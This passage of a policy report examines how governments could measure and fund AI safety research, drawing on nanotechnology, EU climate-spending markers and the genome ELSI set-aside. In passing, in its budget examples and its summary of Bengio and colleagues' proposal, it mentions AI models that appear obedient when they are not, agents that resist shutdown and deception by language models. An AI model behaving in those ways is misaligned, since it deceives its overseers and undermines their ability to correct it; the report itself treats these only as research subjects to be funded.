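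### High-confidence software and cybersecurity

From the 1990s until the late 2010s, NITRD had an area called High Confidence Software and Systems. It covered methods for designing, verifying and certifying dependable software, especially for aircraft, medical devices and other systems where a failure can kill. Its methods were closer to narrow-sense AI safety than those of any other federal research category, since they included mathematical proofs that a system will behave as its designers intended. The area existed because computers were taking control of physical equipment faster than engineers could show that the software was safe.

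NITRD dropped the area when it redrew its categories. Most of its subject matter now falls under software productivity and quality or networked physical systems, two of today's 12 areas. The research continued, but NITRD no longer reports a separate total for it. An analyst can't rebuild the series by adding the totals for the two newer areas, because they also include work on making programmers more productive and on connecting devices.

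Cybersecurity has its own NITRD area, and since 2017 the law on the President's budget has also required a separate analysis of cybersecurity funding across the government. Congress added this requirement in an appropriations act, replacing an older one for homeland security. The analysis has covered more than $10 billion a year, most of it for protecting the government's own networks and similar operations rather than for research. Some amounts are secret. The analysis is therefore a precedent for a legal duty to report on a subject, but not for a research category.

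### Would an AI safety category last?

The nanotechnology figures still appear each year because the law requires their publication. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that many provisions of the 2003 act have no expiry date, although the act's funding authorisations for agencies ended with fiscal 2008. The Council still cites the act as the reason for its yearly report. The National AI Initiative Act already imposes a similar duty for AI research, so officials could add a safety area and its figures would appear with the rest.

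Officials could also remove an AI safety area. The laws behind the NNI and NITRD require spending to be reported by area but let officials choose the areas, which is how the one for high-confidence software could disappear while the yearly report continued. The next administration might replace an AI safety area with one for "security and resilience". A law that named AI safety research, as the budget law names cybersecurity, would be harder to get around. But Congress would have to agree on a definition and keep it current in a field whose vocabulary has changed several times in a decade.

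There is less evidence that outside audits make a category last. The nanotechnology category survived two critical audits, but the White House did not issue the guidance that the first one recommended, and nothing shows that the audits are why the category still exists. Readers did learn from them roughly how wrong the figure was and in which direction. An audit of AI safety spending would need a list of projects with an amount for each, which GAO had when it read 119 abstracts of nanotechnology projects. Agencies that estimate their AI research with a fixed percentage, as the NIH seems to do, may have no such list, and an auditor can't check a percentage that doesn't refer to particular projects.

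The comparison with nanotechnology is weakest on the rule of primary purpose. Some agencies' whole mission was to address risk, so they could apply the rule easily. In fiscal 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency devoted 82 percent of its nanotechnology research to risks and NIOSH 100 percent. The nearest equivalent for AI is NIST's small Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also does other work. Much of the remaining AI safety research would probably come from the NSF, where the auditors found most of the errors. If the NSF reported $20 million of AI safety research and made errors at its 2010 rate, about $7 million of that would be wrongly counted.

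In nanotechnology, studying a danger, such as whether particles harm rats, was also usually separate from making a better product. But research on getting a language model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so the project's main purpose may depend on how the applicant describes it, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same abstract. If safety had its own total, and particularly if Congress set a target for it, applicants and agencies would have a reason to describe more projects as safety research.

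The rule still has some use. Much of the trouble in 2006 came from a simpler, avoidable confusion between research on a technology's dangers and research that uses the technology against other dangers. An AI crosscut could have a separate line for work that uses AI to make other things safer, such as bridge inspection and fraud detection. It could also include instructions for dividing a large centre's budget, which the nanotechnology rules lacked.

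The category's name also matters. An AI budget line called "responsible development" would combine tests for dangerous capabilities with work on fairness and privacy, so its total could rise while spending on the tests fell. The Council avoided a similar problem in 2005 by splitting one area into two reported amounts, and an AI safety category could likewise report these tests separately from the rest.

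## Tagging safety spending with budget markers

A government can measure safety spending by giving each grant a marker, a score for how far the grant serves safety. Grants stay under their existing headings, so the government doesn't need a separate category like the one for nanotechnology. A $2 million robotics grant, for example, would still count toward the robotics total but would also carry a safety score. The OECD has used markers for foreign aid since the late 1990s, and the EU has adapted them to count climate spending in its own budget.

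### How the OECD scores aid projects

The OECD's Rio markers show which aid projects serve the UN treaties on climate change, biodiversity and desertification that grew out of the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. The table summarises the scores in the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who supply the data.

| Score | Name | Meaning |
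|---|---|---|
| 2 | Principal | The objective is fundamental to the project, and the donor would not have funded it otherwise |
| 1 | Significant | The documents state the objective and the donor shaped the project to serve it, but the project has other main aims |
| 0 | Not targeted | Someone examined the project and found no significant aim of this kind |
| Blank | Not assessed | Nobody has examined the project |

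The donors score their own projects, using the documents they relied on when deciding to fund them. They judge what a project is meant to do, not what it achieves. A project to help hospitals cope with diseases that climate change is spreading can get the marker for adapting to climate change, but a project to treat the same diseases can't if its documents don't refer to climate change. Obeying environmental law, limiting the project's own environmental damage, or adding a green roof while renovating a school is not enough for a score of 1.

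A marker applies to the full value of a project, so a $10 million road with a score of 1 adds $10 million to the "significant" total, however little of the money goes toward climate goals. The OECD therefore calls the data "descriptive rather than quantitative". One project can also have several markers. If $60 million of aid has the adaptation marker and $80 million has the marker for cutting emissions, and $30 million of each amount is the same aid with both markers, climate aid is $110 million, not $140 million, because the shared $30 million should be counted only once.

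### How the EU turned scores into amounts

The European Commission wanted a single climate total, so it replaced the OECD's scores with coefficients of 100, 40 and 0 percent. It multiplies each amount by its coefficient, so €50 million at 40 percent counts as €20 million. The names are easy to confuse because "significant" is the OECD's middle score, while in the EU system a "significant" contribution counts at 100 percent and a "moderate" one at 40.

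According to the European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the Commission assigned climate coefficients to individual projects in its transport and energy programme, to types of activity in regional funding, and to whole budget lines in farm payments. Legislators fixed the coefficients for the regional funds in advance, but the Commission could later change those for several other programmes. It mostly applied the coefficients to planned or committed money, some of which was never spent.

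The EU had promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and in 2021 the Commission reported spending €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. The auditors reassessed the figure with the same three coefficients, using published research and their own checks of projects. They concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion and that the true share was around 13 percent. Seven corrections account for €70 billion of the difference.

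| Spending | Commission's coefficient | Auditors' coefficient | Overstatement, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments with basic environmental conditions | 40%, on a fifth of the money | 0 | 17.5 |
| Support for farms in areas with natural constraints | 100% | 0 | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 40% | 0 | 11.6 |
| Payments for climate-friendly and nature-friendly farming | 100% | 40% | 9.4 |
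| Railways in the transport programme | 100% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 100% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Electricity networks in the energy programme | 100% | 40% | 1.7 |

Much of the overstatement came from scoring broad policies instead of projects. In the auditors' sample of 17 village projects that counted at 40 percent, ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action. An official who read the project files would probably have scored most of them 0.

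Research projects are a closer parallel to AI safety, and the Commission had trouble tagging those too. The auditors examined 24 projects in Horizon 2020 and found that nine had a weaker link to climate action than their coefficients implied. Ten air transport projects with similar descriptions and objectives received different coefficients. The nine errors came to about €0.3 billion, or 1 percent of the programme's reported climate spending, not counting any errors in projects the auditors didn't examine.

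### The Commission's reply

The European Commission's *Dépenses climatiques du budget 2014-2020 de l'UE* accepts that the total is approximate but denies that it is unreliable, arguing that such an estimate is sound if its assumptions are clear, reasonable and public. It defends the 100 percent climate marker for railways and electricity networks on the grounds that both meet the EU's criteria for sustainable investment. It adds that the 40 percent marker for railways in regional funding was, if anything, too low.

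The Commission's reply is more convincing on railways than on farming, where it mainly described its new policy and did not defend the old coefficients. If we accept its case on railways and electricity but keep the auditors' farming corrections, the climate share is between 14 and 15 percent, still well below the target.

For 2021–2027 the Commission switched from scoring spending by the funder's intentions to scoring it by its expected effects. In the Commission's example, a cycle path's score used to depend on whether the funder wanted to cut emissions or improve public health. Under the new method, every cycle path gets the same coefficient because it replaces car journeys.

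That approach would suit AI safety less well, because there is no agreed measure of how much an interpretability project reduces the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Officials could give a high score to almost any work that makes models follow instructions better. Scoring intentions also fits the narrow sense of AI safety, which depends on the main aim of the research. But some useful work scores 0 because its authors describe it in other terms.

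### A marker for AI safety

A programme officer could score an award for AI research by answering five questions from the approved application.

1. Does the application name a way in which AI systems could cause serious harm through malfunction, loss of control or misuse? If not, the score is 0.
2. Is the aim to make AI itself safer, as opposed to using AI to make something else safer? If not, the score is 0.
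3. Does the project include specific tasks for this aim, beyond following the funder's general rules on responsible AI? If not, the score is 0.
4. Would the agency have funded the project without the safety aim? If so, the score is 1, and if not, it is 2.
5. How much of the budget pays for the safety tasks, and which sentence of the application supports the score?

An officer who has not read the application should leave the field blank. Otherwise a programme that nobody has assessed would look the same as one with no safety research.

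These questions cover the narrow sense. A second marker could cover the broad sense, and its score should never be lower than the first marker's. The OECD has a similar rule for its general environment marker, which takes a project's highest score for biodiversity, desertification or cutting emissions. The broad total would already include the narrow one, so adding them would count the narrow spending twice.

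The hypothetical awards below are close to the boundaries between scores.

| Award | Narrow-sense score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot, with a standard paragraph on responsible AI | 0 | It has no specific safety tasks |
| The same chatbot, with a study of why it recommends dangerous doses | 1 | The funder mainly wants the chatbot |
| Better planning for household robots, with one task in four on reliable shutdown | 1 | The agency would have funded the planning work anyway |
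| Study of why AI agents resist shutdown, tested on household robots | 2 | Without the safety question there would be no project |
| Interpretability research presented only as a way to understand neural networks | 0 | The application doesn't mention harm |

The last score is the hardest to defend, because the same experiments would score 2 with a different introduction. An agency could reduce this problem by asking every applicant for AI funding whether the project has a safety aim, though some applicants would exaggerate that aim.

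Another choice is whether to allow negative scores. The French government scores its budget from −1 for spending that harms the environment to 3 for the most favourable spending. The European Court of Auditors wanted the European Commission to report harmful spending as well, but the Commission refused, partly because of the extra work. A negative score for AI safety would require officers to decide which research on more capable systems is dangerous. Specialists disagree about that, so a first version would do better without negative scores.

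### Five awards, three totals

Suppose an agency makes five AI awards worth $100 million in total, and an officer scores them for the narrow sense.

| Award | $ million | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception by language models | 10 | Principal |
| Laboratory robots, with a task on reliable shutdown | 20 | Significant |
| Faster training of large models | 30 | Not targeted |
| AI agents for running power grids, with a task on preventing failures | 25 | Significant |
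| AI that spots cracks in bridges | 15 | Not targeted |

The agency could report any of three totals from these scores.

| Method | Calculation | Safety total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Principal only | 10 | 10 |
| Significant at 40 percent | 10 + 0.4 × (20 + 25) | 28 |
| Significant in full | 10 + 20 + 25 | 55 |

Counting only principal awards gives the same $10 million as an exclusive safety category based on main purpose. The marker also identifies the other $45 million as partly serving safety, which an exclusive category would not show. If the agency publishes only one total, readers need to know which method it used, because the same awards could be reported as 10 percent or 55 percent safety spending.

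A single disputed score can matter as much as the choice of method. If a second officer thinks the agency would not have funded the power grid project without its safety aim and scores the award as principal, the three totals become $35 million, $43 million and $55 million. If a third officer thinks the safety task is too minor to count, the totals become $10 million, $18 million and $30 million.

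### Scoring by people or by a model

The model that Aristodemou and colleagues built for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals does not rely on officers to tag projects. In a 2021 survey described in the OECD's *Science and new technology development for energy and the environment*, about 2,900 researchers said which of the 17 goals, if any, their work was relevant to. OECD staff used the answers to train SciBERT, a language model built on scientific papers. According to the OECD's *Bibliometric Indicators, By Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)* (2025), the model uses a text's title and abstract to estimate the probability that it is relevant to each goal. The method divides a project's money among the goals in proportion to these probabilities, as the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* explains.

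A safety version might assign the five awards probabilities of 80, 25, 5, 20 and 2 percent. The safety total would then be 8 + 5 + 1.5 + 5 + 0.3, or $19.8 million, and nobody would have to choose a weight for "significant". The model would apply the same standard to every award and could score old grants with little effort. It might also identify relevant basic research that never uses the word "safety", because it would be trained on researchers' judgements, not a list of terms.

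When the subject is rare, small probabilities can add up to a large error. Suppose an agency spends $500 million on AI research that has nothing to do with safety, and the model gives every project a 2 percent probability of being safety research. The method would report $10 million of safety research where there is none, nearly as much as the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Setting all probabilities below 10 percent to zero would prevent this error but could miss a little real safety work.

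Researchers' own assessments also measure relevance, which is a looser test than purpose. Only 8 percent of the researchers in the OECD survey said their work was relevant to none of the goals. If a survey asked AI researchers whether their work was relevant to safety, many who work mainly on capabilities would probably say yes, and a model trained on their answers would overcount safety work in the same way. Asking whether they would have done the project without the safety aim would give answers closer to the principal score.

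The Research Council of Norway used case officers and a model to score its projects on six environmental categories. Two or three officers read each of 559 applications, and the council used their scores to train and test the model, which it then ran on more than 6,500 projects. In about 20 percent of the applications, two officers strongly disagreed on at least one category. If the disagreements were independent and spread evenly over the six categories, the rate for any one category would be about 4 percent. The rate for AI safety would probably be higher, because many of the Norwegian categories plainly didn't apply to a given project.

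In another arrangement, the model makes suggestions and an official decides. Del Gallo describes such a tool for international statistics on support for sustainable development. Officials can adjust or reject the goals it proposes. The model learned from earlier submissions, so any optimistic tagging in them would carry over into its suggestions. For AI safety, an agency could reverse the order. Officers would score awards first, and the agency would then use the model to pick out some for a second reading, such as those that an officer scored 0 but the model gave a high probability.

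### Objections to a safety marker

The most serious objection is that scores tend to rise when someone rewards high ones. The EU had a climate target to meet, and the revisions the European Court of Auditors examined were upward. The European Commission rescored its 2014–2020 transport and energy projects under later rules, which raised their climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. A reassessment of research projects raised the research programme's climate contribution for 2017 by 41 percent. The Commission replied that it adjusts figures in either direction as better information arrives. The revisions don't prove that officials were trying to reach the target, but a safety marker would need protection against the same pressure. An agency could fix the scoring rules before making awards, publish each score with the sentence that supports it, and have people outside the programme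 rescore a sample every year.

Staff time is a weaker objection for research grants, since officers already read the applications. If scoring took 15 minutes per award, an agency with 2,000 AI awards a year would need 500 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year. If a second officer scored a tenth of the awards, that would add 50 hours. The work would take longer at an agency that has no list of its AI projects, which may be the case at the NIH.

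The 40 percent weight for partly relevant work is harder to justify, because neither the OECD's definition of "significant" nor the EU's definition of "moderate" implies that this share of the money serves the objective. The weight is a convention. The OECD regularly surveys its members on the coefficients they apply when they report to the UN treaties.

The fifth question in the proposed marker would make a weight unnecessary for awards with itemised budgets. If the shutdown task costs $2 million and the power grid task $5 million, the five awards contain $17 million of safety research, not $28 million. The equivalent weight is 16 percent. Agencies that can't get these amounts for every award could collect them for a sample and use the average share as the weight for the rest.

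## Setting aside a share of AI research budgets for safety

A marker lets an agency report what it spends on safety but does not require it to spend more. Some researchers also want governments to reserve a fixed share of their AI research budgets for safety.

### What the proposals ask for

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which calls on large technology companies and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on making AI safe and its use ethical. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent figures in machine learning, are among the paper's 24 authors. The version published in *Science* in 2024 repeats the proposal and estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

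The share applies to each funder's own budget, so a government could comply even if companies did nothing. Because the proposal includes "ethical use", it covers AI safety in the broad sense. But nearly all the problems Bengio and colleagues list, such as interpretability, tests for hazardous capabilities, and models that learn to appear obedient when they are not, belong to AI safety in the narrow sense. An agency could therefore spend its third on fairness and privacy without working on any of the listed problems.

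Bengio and colleagues also describe the share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is a different test from one third of the budget. Suppose an agency has $90 million for AI research. If it spends $30 million each on safety, capabilities and applying existing AI, it passes both tests. If it spends $30 million on safety and $60 million on capabilities, it passes the one-third test but spends twice as much on capabilities as on safety. Bengio and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at one third.

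Under other proposals, companies would set aside computing power instead of money. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for companies to commit a quarter of their computing to safety once models reach 205 on an index of capabilities on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Failing that, ptd wants governments to press companies to do it. The figure of a quarter is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. This is a weak basis for a research budget, because a reactor's safety systems are more like the safeguards on a released model than like research. The demand is small, ptd admits, compared with those of other plans, which would often limit computing for research to less than 20 percent.

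Members of the US House of Representatives have debated fixed amounts. A bill of June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call.

No government appears to have set aside a fixed share of its AI research budget for safety. The UK comes closest to a lasting commitment, but it has promised its AI Security Institute a flat £60 million a year rather than a share. A third of UKRI's targeted AI budget would be about £81 million in 2026–27 and £175 million in 2029–30.

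### What a share would cost in the United States

The cost of a fixed share depends on which budget it applies to. The table uses the President's request for fiscal 2026, which includes $1,834.0 million for the AI component area and $2,822.8 million for all AI research. It compares each share with the lower bounds on identifiable safety spending, which are $11.0 million in the narrow sense and $56.0 million in the broad sense. The 5 percent rows use the share set in US genome law.

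| Rule | $ million | Multiple of narrow floor | Multiple of broad floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the AI area | 611 | 56 | 11 |
| One third of all AI research | 941 | 86 | 17 |
| 5 percent of the AI area | 92 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5 percent of all AI research | 141 | 13 | 2.5 |

The multiples exaggerate how much spending would have to grow, because the floors leave out safety work that agencies don't report separately. But even if narrow-sense spending were five times the floor, a third of the AI area's budget would still be 11 times that amount.

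The AI area is a better base than the total for all AI research. Under a rule covering the full total, the NIH's work on large medical datasets alone would create an obligation of $108 million. The full total is also less stable. NITRD revised the 2024 total upward by 30 percent, so a one-third rule would have added $299 million to that year's obligation after the year had ended. Agencies could also reduce the obligation by counting less of their work as AI. If the NIH went back to the percentage of its large-dataset work that it once counted as AI, the obligation for 2026 would fall by $26 million, even if the research stayed the same.

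Legislators would also have to decide whether every agency must meet the share or only the government as a whole. If every agency had to, setting aside a third of AI research budgets would require DARPA to spend $80.6 million on safety and Veterans Affairs, which probably uses most of its AI money for medical care, to spend $17.0 million. If only the government as a whole had to, the White House would have to divide the obligation among agencies.

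### The missing numerator

To check compliance, an auditor would need the total safety research spending of all agencies covered by the rule, calculated using one written definition, and a list of the projects counted.

No figure exists for the share of US federal AI research spending that goes to safety, because NITRD collects only one amount per agency for the whole AI area. If the NSF claimed that a third of its AI research was about safety, nobody outside the agency could disprove this without reading the grants.

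### The genome budget

The closest precedent is the share of the US human genome budget that Congress reserved for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). *Adapt or perish?* recounts that in 1988 the biologist James Watson, at the press conference announcing his appointment to lead the Human Genome Project, unexpectedly said the NIH should fund work on the project's social implications. Watson set the share at 3 percent of the budget and raised it to 5 percent in 1991, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

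Congress then wrote the share into law. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* dates the mandate to 1990, but the notes to *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute* date the section to June 1993. According to the text on FindLaw, the director of the NIH's genome institute must set aside "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for its genome work. The director can be exempted for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals passed review.

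According to *We have never been ELSI researchers*, the programme's early priorities were privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic technologies into medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and public and professional education. The set-aside made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. The programme outlived the genome project, and Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, credit it with fostering a global field of study. All three work in that field, so they have a stake in that assessment.

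Others criticised the programme. A 1996 commentary in *Science* reported complaints that it had a "blurry mandate" and was removed from how people would use the science. An independent review in 2000 found that too few kinds of researcher took part. Watson said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that it studied the social consequences of genetics but did little to steer the research, and that its place inside the genome project prevented independent criticism. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports Kitcher's objections and still proposes a 5 percent share for research on geoengineering, provided the work is independent.

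The genome share was easy to administer because one director controlled one appropriation and ran a dedicated grant programme. The amount counted toward the share was essentially that programme's budget, so nobody had to search thousands of genetics grants for work on ethics. Federal AI research has no single appropriation, but Congress could set up a similar arrangement at one agency. Five percent of the NSF's requested AI research for 2026 is $25.8 million, more than the planned total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the agency could spend it through a dedicated programme. This rule wouldn't count safety research in the NSF's other programmes, but anyone could check whether the agency had followed it.

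### Arguments over a fixed share

The case for a share rests mainly on the claim that private funders neglect safety. A company earns the profits from a more capable model but bears only part of the harm the model might do. Bengio and colleagues compare this to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. Safety research also benefits competitors, which gives a company a reason to underinvest in it and a government a reason to pay for it. Opponents can answer that the leading developers already employ many safety researchers, because customers won't buy a model that misbehaves. That answer holds for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing for failures that might appear only in much more capable systems, or for work that would show a company's own product to be unsafe. The neglect argument supports spending public money on the problems companies ignore, but it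 gives no estimate of how much money those problems need.

The most practical objection is that there are too few researchers to use the money well. If a safety researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing, a third of the AI area would pay for about 1,500 of them, and an agency that had to spend the money at once would fund weak proposals. Supporters can point out that the genome programme helped build the field it funded and had an escape clause for years with too few good proposals. The comparison has limits, because technology companies were not also competing to hire the ethicists and lawyers. Starting the share at 5 percent and raising it as good applications arrive would deal with most of this problem. Training would also help, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved, 35 to 0, a bill directing the NSF to fund fellowships for people who build and evaluate trustworthy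 AI.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. Auditors found that 18 percent of reported spending on nanotechnology's risks went to projects that were not mainly about risks, even though agencies had no target to meet. With a one-third target, a programme manager whose grants are 10 percent safety research would find it much easier to relabel other grants as safety research than to replace them. Published project lists and outside rescoring, as with markers, would limit this but not stop it. The pressure to relabel also grows with the size of the share, which is a good reason to prefer a small share that officials can meet honestly.

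The last objection is that a share is rigid, because it rises and falls with the AI budget whatever safety research needs. A third of all federal AI research comes to $1,397 million on the 2025 estimate and $941 million on the 2026 request, and no change in the risks justifies the difference. But a fixed amount is also rigid, and it becomes a smaller share of the AI budget whenever that budget grows, as the British institute's will. Obernolte told the committee that it was "not possible right now" to know how much the US centre needs. If legislators can't set the right amount for one office, they are unlikely to set the right percentage for a whole government, so whichever they choose should include a review date.

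### What Congress could change

Congress could amend the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to produce the missing figure for AI safety spending without setting a required share. The act, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires officials to send Congress a yearly budget report that includes "a disaggregation of spending", but it does not specify the categories. The amendment could require each agency to report its AI safety research as a separate amount, with a definition and a list of projects. These figures would also help the advisory committee that the act created to advise on the balance of funding and on whether safety gets adequate attention.

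An amendment wouldn't guarantee prompt figures. The act already sets a deadline of 90 days after the President's budget request, but the fiscal 2026 figures came out about nine months after the request.

In January 2026 the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a hearing to inform legislation that would renew and update the act. The bill the committee approved in June, H.R. 9363, is much narrower. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would put the centre into law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but leave the reporting clause unchanged. It sets no share for safety and creates no safety category. The $20 million a year it would authorise equals 1.1 percent of the AI area in the 2026 request, and Obernolte's $100 million would have been 5.5 percent.

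The bill would still help analysts a little by requiring the Commerce Department to report the centre's budget to Congress every year. This would prevent gaps like the one in fiscal 2025, when the budget documents gave no amount. The committee also added explainability and interpretability research to the bill by voice vote. The bill lets officials define the AI systems the centre would cover, with 180 days to publish a definition and the power to update it. Congress could let officials define "AI safety research" the same way, which would keep the definition current but also let each administration rewrite it.

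The committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0, and AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since. Congress could also add a reporting clause to two other bills. H.R. 8516 would also amend the 2020 act, and the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, covers AI standards, evaluation and research. All three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

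Democrats take control of both houses after the lame-duck session (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Any new bill will have to start again in committee. It may find sponsors in the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). George Whitesides, one of its chairs, wrote an amendment to H.R. 9363 that would have the centre track how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves.
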